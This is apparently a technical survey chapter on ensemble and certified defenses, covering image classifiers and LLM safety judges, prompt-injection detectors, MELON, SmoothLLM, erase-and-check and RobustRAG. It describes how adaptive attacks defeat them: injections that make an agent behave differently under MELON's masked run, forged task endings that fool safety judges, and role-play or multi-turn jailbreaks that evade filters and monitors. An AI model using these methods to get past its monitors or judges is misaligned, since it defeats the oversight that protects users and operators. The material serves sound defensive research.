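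In the full defense, the members are layers of a single network, each with its own small classifier. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the whole network classify a dog as a car, the middle layers often still classify it as a dog. The network also receives several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. This version takes the third-highest or a similar score instead of the median. They reported that, without adversarial training, it reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at the 8/255 bound, which rivaled the best models of the time.

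Taking the median stops one member from dominating, but it also makes the gradient less useful to an attack. In the example, a small change to the third member's scores has no effect on the output, so the gradient contains no information about that member. If the attack raises the first member's dog score, another member soon sets the median, and the direction that helps the attack changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted this "cat-and-mouse" effect, but it is a form of gradient masking.

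To get around CrossMax, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, replaced it with a plain mean, attacked that version, and tried the resulting images on the real defense. The table shows how accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images fell as they added to the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack on the real defense | 61.8% |
| PGD on the real defense, 500 steps | 54.0% |
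| PGD on the version with a mean, then transfer | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, then more PGD on the real defense, with restarts | 11.3% |

The version with a mean was easy to break, which could have meant that CrossMax was supplying real robustness. The transferred images ruled this out, because they fooled the real defense far more often than images optimized against it directly. Most of the transferred images that failed were probably close to fooling it, so PGD could start from them and succeed despite the real defense's poor gradients. The final accuracy of 11.3% is about what guessing among ten classes would achieve.

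An existing test could have exposed the problem earlier. The evaluator retrains a classifier's last layer so that every image is known to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack finds them. The attack from the original evaluation found only 60% of these examples. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also argued that attacks on their model produce images that look like the target class to people, as attacks on robust models often do. Zhang and colleagues reply that a model can have this property even if it has almost no robustness.

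Zhang and colleagues also got their own first results wrong, initially reporting final accuracies of 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced part of the attack's success to a bug. Each new round started from the previous round's altered image and measured the 8/255 limit from there instead of from the original. The total change reached about 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty, enough to obscure the picture with noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the table shows their corrected figure of 11.3%. The results of the earlier stages didn't change, so they are still evidence of gradient masking. Schlarmann, Croce and Hein described a similar transfer attack at about the same time.

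Fort maintains that the defense has some robustness, and reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version under correctly bounded attacks. That is less than half the 48% in the original paper, and a stronger attack might lower it further. Fort also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count, because they change what people see. When a lecture audience was shown an altered image of a house and a short list of labels, most chose "road", as the model did. Two hand-picked images are weak evidence, but the argument is fair for any image whose true label has become doubtful.

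### Error-correcting codes and EMPIR

A 2019 defense by Verma and Swami used an aggregator from communications engineering. Each class has a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and each network in the ensemble predicts one digit of it. The system returns the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted string. If every pair of codewords differs in at least five places, the system still returns the right class when two digits are wrong. Verma and Swami also expected attacks to transfer poorly between the networks, because each network learns to divide the classes differently.

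They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.031, and nearly 40% at a bound of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image gray. They took the declining curve as evidence against gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, because accuracy at 0.5 should have been close to chance or lower. In the code, Tramèr's team found that each network's output went through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1, then a logarithm, then the conversion to class probabilities, and that the attack's loss took another logarithm. Rounding errors in this chain can remove most of the gradient.

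Removing the unnecessary operations and using a more stable loss reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts per label, reduced accuracy to below 5%. The code could correct a few independent errors, but the attack could change many digits at once.

EMPIR, from 2020, takes a majority vote of three networks, one at full precision and two that store numbers in only two or four bits. Since a vote has no useful gradient, Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' class probabilities. They expected to need a better attack, because fooling two networks is enough to change the majority, while the average also depends on the third. But 100 steps of PGD on the average reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation bound of 0.031. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% at a bound more than three times as large.

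In all three cases, the attacker optimized a smooth substitute for the aggregator and used the real aggregator only to finish the attack or check the result. The substitute has to favor inputs that also fool the real aggregator. The average worked against EMPIR, but Dbouk and Shanbhag's attacks showed that it can fail against a randomized pair of classifiers with separate weaknesses.

### Making the branches agree

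Some defenses run several branches and treat disagreement as a sign of attack. Temporal Dependency, a 2019 defense for speech recognition, transcribes a recording twice, once in full and once with the end cut off. For normal speech, the shorter transcript should match the beginning of the longer one. An adversarial change designed for the whole recording may stop working when part of it is missing, so the defense flags the recording if the transcripts differ by too many letters. The version that is hardest to attack cuts the recording at a random point between 20% and 80% of its length.

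Its designers tried three adaptive attacks, one of them almost right. However, that attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion, a standard sign of a faulty attack. Tramèr and colleagues used essentially the same idea and minimized

$$L\big(f(x'),t\big)+L\big(f(x'_{\text{pre}}),t_{\text{pre}}\big),$$

where $t$ is the sentence the attacker wants, $x'_{\text{pre}}$ is the shortened recording, and $t_{\text{pre}}$ is the matching beginning of $t$. If the target is "open the window", the half-length recording might have to give "open the". Both terms aim at the attacker's fixed sentence. If the second aimed at whatever the full recording currently produced, the two transcripts would chase each other.

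To handle the random cut, they optimized for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% together, and the result also worked at points in between. Every attack produced the chosen sentence and passed the check. The median distortion rose by about 12%, from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels. The check forces the attacker to make the branches agree, which adds little distortion when the same optimization controls every branch. The attack on feature squeezing by He and colleagues, described earlier, also made the defense's branches agree on a wrong label.

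### What each rule asks of an attacker

LLM defenses combine answers with simpler arithmetic than CrossMax does. How hard they are to attack depends mostly on how many members the rule requires an attacker to fool. The figures below assume five independent members, each of which misses 20% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests. For the judge, they assume that 20% of replies contain text that can manipulate it.

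| Rule | What the attacker must do | Attack succeeds | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Fool three of five members | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Any alarm blocks | Fool all five | 0.03% | 23% |
| Mean score | Move the average past a threshold, perhaps through one very confident member | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores |
| One judge reads all five replies | Get one manipulative reply in front of the judge | Up to 67% | Depends on the judge |

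*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested prompt injections against single judges and majority-vote committees. The strongest attack, an automated search, changed the verdict or moved the score by at least two points in 42.9% of attempts on Claude 3 Opus and 73.8% on the small open model Gemma 3 4B. It succeeded in 26.8% of attempts against a committee of five different models and 19.3% against a committee of seven.

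Voting alone can't easily explain this improvement. If the five judges they tested individually had formed a committee and failed independently at their own rates, a majority would have failed about 66% of the time. The texts in the committee test must therefore have fooled each member less often, probably because the search had tuned them to one judge. In the transfer tests, such texts worked 58.3% of the time between open models but only 35.2% of the time from open models to the stronger commercial ones. The committee also needed 60% agreement for a decision, which means three of five judges but five of seven, so the larger committee also had a stricter rule. An attacker who scored each candidate text on the whole committee might do much better, as the combined attacks on image ensembles did.

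Committees can, however, catch some attacks that filters looking for commands miss. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* separates attacks that order a judge to give a certain verdict from attacks that shift the verdict by manipulating the content or its context. A filter can recognize the wording of a command, but catching the second kind requires comparing the verdicts of several models.

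Attackers can also make a committee's members disagree. Maloyan and Namiot drew some of their methods from a public contest in which people wrote essays to make LLM judges disagree as much as possible. If a system refuses whenever its members disagree, someone who controls a web page could put such text on it to stop an agent from completing its task.

### Any-alarm rules and their false positives

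In the table above, an any-alarm rule is the hardest to beat if the members fail independently. *WAInjectBench* (2025) compared it with a majority vote on prompt injections aimed at web agents, using five detectors for text and five for images. None of the attackers adapted to the detectors.

| Input | Rule | Attacks detected | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Best single detector | 27.7% | 0.1% |
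| Text | Any alarm | 30.8% | 1.7% |
| Text | Majority vote | 5.9% | 0% |
| Images | Best single detector | 38.1% | 0.2% |
| Images | Any alarm | 49.8% | 13.8% |
| Images | Majority vote | 1.2% | 0% |

The majority vote did badly partly because two of the five text detectors caught nothing, so it could catch an attack only when the other three all did. Adding weak members to a majority vote can make it worse than its best member, even when no attacker targets the vote itself.

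A less obvious problem with the any-alarm rule was that the extra text detectors added nearly all of their false alarms but few new detections. The detectors' separate false positive rates add up to 1.7%, exactly the combined rate, so they almost never flagged the same harmless text. Their detection rates add up to 55%, but together they caught only 30.8% of attacks, because they mostly caught the same ones. Combining the image detectors did catch noticeably more attacks. One of those detectors was JailGuard, which looks for disagreement among replies to altered inputs. It caught 6.8% of the attacks and flagged 4.5% of the harmless images.

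Even a small false positive rate can interrupt many tasks if an agent stops at any alarm. If the agent reads 20 harmless passages during a task and errors are independent, a 1.7% rate would interrupt about 29% of tasks. The best single text detector would interrupt about 2%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore recommends measuring false positives on the agent's own tool outputs and calculating the share of tasks they would block. In its tests, the format of the input alone could change the false positive rate, so results on ordinary prose are a poor guide.

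The value of adding another detector depends on what the existing ones miss. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combined a language model with fixed rules and a check on behavior. With Qwen3 as the model, the extra checks raised the share of attacks caught from 43.4% to 55.2%, but they also raised false positives from 2.2% to 11.6%. Most of the additional attacks caught were easy ones. With Gemma 4, the rules caught no attack that the model had missed and raised false positives from 11.4% to 16.8%.

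An adaptive attacker needs one text that gets past every detector. Many successful injections look like routine business notes, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a filter that lacks the context can't flag these notes without also flagging many harmless texts. If so, lowering the threshold or adding another similar filter won't solve the problem.

### Judge models

Unlike a vote over labels, a judge model can evaluate what a reply means. But it reads text that the attacker has influenced, so the attacker can try to fool the judge instead of the members.

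In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful. They had another model retell the replies as stories, without changing whether they were harmful, and separately added harmless text before and after each reply. The table gives the share of harmful replies that each judge called safe.

| Judge | Original replies | Retold as stories | Harmless text added |
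|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original replies, but it missed every harmful one once Eiras and colleagues surrounded the replies with harmless text. The HarmBench classifier looked more stable, but it missed 94% of the harmful replies when the researchers added a long enough harmless passage at the end. Asking the judge to rate the reply as safe had almost no effect. The researchers edited the replies directly, whereas a real attacker would have to write a prompt that makes the model produce such a reply. They considered this feasible but didn't test it.

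An attacker may also make a judge grade the wrong text. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) describes attacks that imitate the end of the judge's task and the start of a new one. The judge then grades the harmless text in the forged task and returns "safe". Adaptive attacks also broke the paper's defense, which trains the judge to resist this.

Success rates for manipulating judges vary widely. In *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025), simple injections changed the judge's choice between two answers about 5% of the time, and attacks on its justification succeeded 15% to 17% of the time. An earlier optimized attack reached 22.8% and 24.1%. Maloyan and Namiot's much higher rates also count large changes to a numerical score, which are easier to cause than a changed preference. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge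 (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten judge models and found no family that resisted every attack. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that short phrases optimized on a small model can also raise scores from much larger judges, so keeping a judge's weights secret doesn't fully protect it.

Judges make many mistakes even when nobody targets them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful after attacks on four open models. People rated only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance on average. Best-of-N attacks, which produce many replies per request, gained the most from these errors.

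This finding mainly means that published attack success rates can be too high. But a defense that selects replies has the reverse problem, because it can select the harmful replies that its judge mistakes for safe ones. Suppose an attack makes all ten candidate replies harmful, and the system returns any candidate that its judge calls safe. If the judge misses 4% of harmful replies and its errors are independent, the system would return a harmful reply 34% of the time.

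### Winning a majority or corrupting one judge

SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth judge each reply separately and then take a majority vote. A reply that fools the judge adds only one vote, so the attacker has to get similar text into most of the replies. But the votes aren't independent, because the same judge evaluates every reply and text that fools it once will probably fool it again.

For open-ended tasks, SecInfer has a single judge read representative replies together and pick one. If each reply has a 20% chance of containing manipulative text, as assumed above, going from five replies to 20 lowers the chance that a majority contain it from 5.8% to 0.06%, but raises the chance that at least one such reply reaches the judge from 67% to 99%. SecInfer's grouping step doesn't prevent this, because an unusual reply can form its own group and be passed to the judge.

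The attack then works only if the judge obeys, and SecInfer's judge withstood the adaptive attacks that its designers tried. That judge compares replies and has the user's trusted instruction, so it is probably harder to manipulate than one that scores each reply. Tasks with a fixed list of answers avoid the problem because the aggregator only counts labels and never reads free text that could manipulate it.

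### Two runs of the same agent

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, compare an agent's behavior with and without the user's task. Their reasoning is that an agent under the control of an injected instruction no longer depends much on what the user asked for. At each step, MELON does the following:

1. It runs the agent normally, with the user's task and everything its tools have returned so far.
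2. It runs the agent again on the same tool outputs, but replaces the user's task with a neutral one, such as summarizing the content and carrying out any instructions in it.
3. It stores the tool calls from this masked run and compares them with the calls the normal run is about to make. If any two are similar enough, it stops the agent.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the day's appointments, and one calendar entry contains an instruction to email a file to a stranger. If the normal run and the masked run both try to send that email, the request can't have come from the user, because the masked run never saw the user's task. MELON keeps the masked run's earlier calls because the normal run may finish part of the user's task before following the injection. MELON also ignores the wording of the replies, which can differ even when the actions match. When Zhu and colleagues compared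 whole replies instead, attack success in one test rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

Zhu and colleagues tested four standard attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark. On GPT-4o, MELON reduced the attacks' average success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack also fell, from 80.4% to 68.0%. MELON raised false alarms on 9.28% of harmless tasks. All of these tasks asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider such tasks genuine risks, but a user who wrote the list would still call the alarm false. MELON also roughly doubles the number of model calls.

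The defense's failures already suggested how an attacker could beat it. Of 66 attacks that got through, 73% achieved their goal through the text of the reply, for example by recommending an expensive purchase, so they needed no suspicious tool call. In another 15%, the masked run tried to fetch information that the normal run already had, so the two runs' tool calls didn't match.

Nasr and colleagues then ran their automated search against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, where the original tests had found an average attack success rate of 1.27%. The search reached 76% without information about how the defense worked. It happened to find injections that triggered the malicious call only when the user's task was present. When the attacking model had the full design, it soon wrote injections instructing the agent to behave differently during the summarizing run, and success rose to 95%. Human attackers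 also succeeded 69 times.

MELON treats agreement between its two runs as suspicious, so it depends on an injected instruction having the same effect in both. The attacker broke it by making the behavior differ between the runs. Temporal Dependency treated disagreement as suspicious, and its attackers made the branches agree. In both cases, the attacker's input reached every branch, and the attacker could write it for all of them at once. Keeping MELON's neutral task secret or varying it might stop an injection that mentions summarizing, but the normal run would still be the only one containing the user's task, and the 76% attack exploited that difference.

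The paper's formal guarantee doesn't cover this attack either. It considers an extended version with $n$ different neutral tasks, which averages how closely each masked run matches the normal one and raises an alarm above a threshold $\theta$. If the runs are independent and the expected similarity under attack is $\mu_V > \theta$, the chance of missing the attack is at most

$$\exp\big(-2n(\mu_V-\theta)^2\big).$$

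With 100 masked runs, $\mu_V=0.7$ and $\theta=0.5$, the chance of missing the attack is at most about 0.03%. But the attacker writes the injection and so influences $\mu_V$. If $\mu_V$ falls to 0.3, the same inequality in the other direction gives at most a 0.03% chance of catching the attack. Extra runs then make the detector more likely to miss it, much as extra copies hurt SmoothLLM when most of them fail.

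Attack success alone can also make MELON look better than it is, because it doesn't measure whether the user still gets a correct answer. *MINE* (2026), which proposes a rival defense, tested several systems on answering questions from documents with two injected passages. MELON kept attack success low, but mostly by discarding the document that contained the answer. Its accuracy fell to 9.80% on ordinary documents and 0.86% on long ones. The test was unfavorable to MELON, because the attack was designed against *MINE*'s own filter and MELON was built for agents that call tools.

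RobustRAG, a defense for systems that answer from retrieved documents, keeps one injected passage from reaching every run. It gives the model each passage separately and then combines the answers, so an attacker who controls one passage can directly influence only one answer.

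## What certificates guarantee in images and in text

RobustRAG and several other multi-sample defenses come with certificates. A certificate is a proof, so an attacker can't break the defense within the stated limit by using a better search or a cleaner gradient. A certificate's value depends on how much the limit covers and what the proof assumes.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Let $f$ be an ordinary classifier and $\varepsilon$ Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn separately for every pixel value. The smoothed classifier is

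$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big].$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing this label. Suppose $f$ gives label $A$ to noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p_A$, and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ returns $A$ for every image closer to $x$ than

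$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Distance here means the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. With two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the radius is simply $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx 1.28$ and the radius is 0.64.

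The proof looks for the worst possible classifier. When an attacker adds a change $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies keeps its shape and moves by $\delta$. If the move is short, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and most noisy copies could have come from either image. The defender knows only that $f$ answers $A$ on 90% of the old cloud. The classifier that does worst under these conditions puts all its wrong answers on the side toward which the cloud moves, behind a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its share of votes for $A$ after the attack is

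$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big).$$

In the example, a change of length 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to 75%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Any real classifier does at least this well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the defender cannot guarantee a larger radius without knowing more about $f$.

The argument holds regardless of how $f$ works or how the attacker found $\delta$. It holds even if the noisy copies share every weakness and the attacker knows the weights and can compute the average over the noise exactly. Expectation over transformation, which broke many randomized defenses, therefore can't change the smoothed label inside the radius.

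### The cost of a radius, and what lies outside it

The defender can only estimate $p_A$ by classifying a finite number of copies. In the best case, all $n$ copies get the same label, and the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. The table shows the resulting two-class radius for $\sigma=0.5$.

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
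|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.9 |

Ten copies, the number used in many SmoothLLM tests, would certify almost nothing even if they all agreed. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to certify each ImageNet image, which took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close.

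Smoothing also lowers accuracy, since $f$ has to classify very noisy images. The best ImageNet model for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, and 49% were both correctly classified and certified at that radius. For the best model at a radius of 3.0, the figures were 44% and 12%.

These radii are small compared with the attacks in earlier sections. A change of length 1.0 can alter 1,000 pixel values by eight levels each. The usual bound of 8/255 lets an attacker alter every value by eight levels, a change of length 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 12 on an ImageNet image. A radius of 0.5 on ImageNet covers a change to every value only if each moves by less than about a third of a level. A sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels can produce a change of length 35.

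Attackers can also stay inside the certified radius and bring the vote close to a tie, so that a system with a limited number of copies keeps abstaining.

### SmoothLLM's conditional guarantee

SmoothLLM uses the noise and the vote from randomized smoothing, but its guarantee rests on a different argument. Robey and colleagues call an adversarial suffix to a harmful request $k$-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed.

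From this assumption, the chance that the vote stops the attack follows in two steps. Let the prompt have $L$ characters, $b$ of them in the suffix. SmoothLLM picks $c=\lfloor qL\rfloor$ positions at random and fills each with a random character from an alphabet of $v$. The number of picked positions $i$ that fall in the suffix follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Each new character differs from the old one with probability $(v-1)/v$. A single copy therefore stops the attack with probability

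$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{c}\frac{\binom{b}{i}\binom{L-b}{c-i}}{\binom{L}{c}}\ \sum_{j=k}^{i}\binom{i}{j}\frac{(v-1)^j}{v^i}.$$

(In this notation, the SmoothLLM paper prints $\binom{c}{i}$ where $\binom{b}{i}$ belongs.) The copies are independent once the prompt is fixed, and a tie counts as a refusal, so the vote fails only if fewer than half of the copies stop the attack. It therefore succeeds with probability

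$$1-\sum_{j<N/2}\binom{N}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{N-j}.$$

The next table shows this calculation for ten copies of the average Llama 2 jailbreak prompt, which has 168 characters (95 of them in the suffix), with 16 characters replaced at random.

| Changed characters needed to break the attack ($k$) | One copy stops it | The vote stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 39% | 34% |
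| 12 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 17 or more | 0% | 0% |

The guarantee collapses between $k=8$ and $k=10$, and the attacker determines $k$ by choosing the suffix. This is a weaker kind of guarantee than the one for images, where the defender measures $p_A$ on the image at hand and the conclusion covers every attack within the radius. The text guarantee covers only attacks that are fragile enough, and a defender who receives a new prompt cannot tell how fragile it is.

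Without the assumption, this amount of noise certifies nothing. Replacing 16 of 168 characters leaves any given character untouched in about 90% of the copies. If an attacker changes one character, the change therefore survives in most copies, and a model that reacted to that character could reverse the vote. Character noise leaves most of the prompt unchanged, whereas Gaussian noise disturbs every pixel value in every copy, which makes a small change hard to distinguish from the noise.

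### Revisions of the guarantee, and fluent attacks

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna. They changed more and more characters in GCG and PAIR attacks and found no threshold at which success dropped to zero. It fell roughly exponentially and then leveled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with random swaps, the success rate after $k$ changes was about

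$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013.$$

They therefore replace the strict assumption with a looser one, under which an attack with at least $k$ changed characters still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If $X$ is the number of picked positions in the suffix, each copy stops the attack with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{P}(X\ge k)$, and the vote formula stays the same. In their example, an operator wants to stop 95% of attacks and accepts $\varepsilon=0.05$, for which the curve gives $k=6$. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 24 changes, each copy stops the attack with probability at least about 0.93. They suggest ten copies, though by their formula three would stop 98% of attacks.

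The revision fits the data better, but its curve is an average over many suffixes, while the vote formula describes repeated draws on one prompt. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive almost any alteration and the rest survive none. The average survival rate is 5%, but adding copies would never bring the attack's success rate below 5%. Such a mixture would produce a curve that levels off above zero. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt, so their numbers describe suffixes that nobody optimized to survive changes. They say the fitted values apply only to the combination of model, attack and noise type they tested.

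PAIR's readable prompts lost effectiveness more slowly than GCG's suffixes and leveled off at a higher success rate. If such a prompt still works on more than half of the altered copies, the attack wins the majority vote.

Pratap and colleagues explain why fluent jailbreaks violate the assumption altogether. In a role-play or a hypothetical scenario, the attack is spread across the whole prompt instead of confined to a compact suffix, so breaking it would take more changes than SmoothLLM makes, as in the last row of the table above. They found a similar failure in a monitor that accumulates evidence of harm over a conversation. Its guarantee of quick detection holds only if the evidence grows once an attack begins. But attackers can split a request into innocent-looking turns, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of the successful jailbreaks.

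Another line of work makes no assumption about the attack. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) considers any defense that averages a model's behavior over random versions of a prompt, and computes the lowest possible average for any prompt within a given distance of the original. As in the Gaussian proof, the worst model fails mainly on the versions that the attack makes much more common. Finding those versions is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space. The certificate covers only the event that the model doesn't output "sure", and a model can comply without using that word.

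### Hiding tokens instead of changing them

An ensemble member's output can't depend on text that the member never receives. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, where each member receives the full system prompt and chat template but only a random sample of the user's tokens. The members then vote on whether the request is safe.

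Suppose the user's prompt has $n$ tokens, each member receives $s$ of them, and an attacker replaces $r$. The chance that a member receives none of the replaced tokens is

$$P_0=\binom{n-r}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

Such a member's input is the same with or without the attack, so its vote is the same too. In the worst case, the attacker controls all the other members. That can take a share $1-P_0$ of the votes from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, so the decision is certain to hold only if

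$$p_A-p_B>2(1-P_0).$$

When each member sees 10 tokens of a 100-token prompt, this method can certify robustness to at most six replaced tokens, even if the members are nearly unanimous. With 20 tokens per member, the maximum is three. With 50, it is zero, because a single replaced token appears in half the members' inputs.

The paper's algorithm uses the condition $p_A-p_B>1-2P_0$, which is too weak, so the certified radii it returns are too large. With 50 tokens per member, it would certify any majority against one replaced token, but a 60% majority could fall to 10% if the model reacted to that token.

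The experimental results don't depend on that condition. A language model handles a few scattered tokens badly, so Cheng and colleagues first trained Llama 3 on prompts with random tokens missing. Gradient-based attacks then succeeded 1.2% of the time, down from 84.2%. The system kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for character noise. Even with a correct condition, six tokens is a small allowance, because someone who rewrites a request as a story changes nearly all of its tokens.

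### Erase-and-check

A vote needs a majority of members that the attack doesn't reach. If a single alarm blocks the prompt, one such member is enough, and erase-and-check uses this to cover much longer attacks. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, start with a filter that labels text harmful or safe. In the simplest version, the system does the following:

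1. It runs the filter on the whole prompt.
2. It erases the last token and runs the filter again, then the last two tokens, and so on up to $d$.
3. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

When an attacker appends up to $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the erased versions is exactly the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the system must also reject the attacked prompt, whatever tokens were added. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, which can be measured without running an attack. This rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100%, on 120 test requests, with a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. Without the erasing step, 12 tokens added by GCG reduced that classifier's detection rate to zero.

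The same argument works if the attacker adds tokens elsewhere, as long as the system checks every place they could be. The last column of the table gives the number of checks for a 50-token prompt with $d=20$.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | What the system erases | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last tokens, up to $d$ | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | Every block of up to $d$ tokens | 811 |
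| Scattered anywhere | Every set of up to $d$ tokens | About 100 trillion |

In the scattered case, even $d=6$ took 28 seconds per prompt with the small classifier. Allowing several separate blocks also multiplies the work because the system must check every combination of positions.

Each check is another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts and 811 would block nearly all of them. The measured false alarm rates are much lower, partly because the versions of one prompt are so similar. Kumar and colleagues had also trained the small classifier on harmless prompts with tokens erased. It passed 98.3% of harmless prompts when the system erased each block of up to 30 tokens in turn. Llama 2, without such training, passed 97% when the system erased up to 20 tokens from the end.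 Its accuracy fell faster in the block version, and Kumar and colleagues tested it there only up to 12 tokens.

Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no reason to make their own harmless prompts look harmful, so the guarantee only needs to cover harmful prompts made to look harmless. This is reasonable for jailbreaks, but with prompt injection, a third party might want to trigger refusals.

"Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting" also tests a faster variant that checks only a random 30% of the erased versions of a prompt. This variant caught over 90% of GCG attacks in a fraction of the time, but it has no certificate, because the sample may not include the version in which exactly the attack has been erased.

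The proof covers only text added to a request that the filter would flag, and that request must appear word for word in the prompt. An attacker can avoid this by rewording the request, for example as a story, because erasing tokens from the story does not recover the plain request. Pratap and colleagues found that with fluent jailbreaks from public websites, the number of tokens erased made no difference to the success rate.

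### Image patches and retrieved passages

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image, such as a sticker on a road sign, in which the attacker may change everything. Such changes are far too large for the radius of randomized smoothing, but a defender can use the patch's limited area. Levine and Feizi's 2020 defense classifies one narrow vertical band of the image at a time, with the rest hidden, and takes a vote across the bands.

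An image 32 pixels wide has 32 bands that are 4 pixels wide, counting those that wrap around the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most $5+4-1=8$ of them, and the votes from the other 24 bands stay the same. The attacker can move up to eight votes from the leading label to another, so a lead of more than 16 is safe. If the vote is 25 to 7, for example, the worst result under attack is 17 to 15. The defense uses every band instead of a random sample, so it has no sampling error.

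The drawback is that each member has to recognize the object from an eighth of the picture. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that certified image classifiers can lose more than 10 to 20 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

RobustRAG uses the same structure for text, with retrieved passages in place of image bands. A search engine returns, say, ten passages for a question. An ordinary system gives them all to the model at once, so one malicious passage can control the answer. RobustRAG instead has the model answer ten times, once per passage. An attacker who controls $k'$ passages controls at most $k'$ answers, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works and can write anything in those passages.

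For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Injected passages push the lowest-ranked genuine ones out of the top ten but don't change the answers from the genuine passages that remain. If the leading answer from those passages is ahead by more than $k'$ votes, no injection can change the result. With one injected passage and nine genuine answers split 5, 3 and 1, the lead is two, so the answer is safe. The required lead is half what it is for image patches, because an injected passage only adds a vote, while a patch can also take one away.

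Free text is harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues give two solutions:

- **Keywords.** The system extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each one once per answer, and keeps those that reach a threshold. The model then answers the question from these keywords alone, without the passages. A malicious answer can raise any count by only one. To certify a question, the researchers list the keywords close enough to the threshold for the attacker to decide whether they stay, run the model on every possible combination, and take the worst result.
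- **Word by word.** At each step, the system adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token. No single run can add more than 1 to any token's total, so the attacker can't overcome a large enough lead. When the lead is small, the system uses the token that the model would have chosen without any passages.

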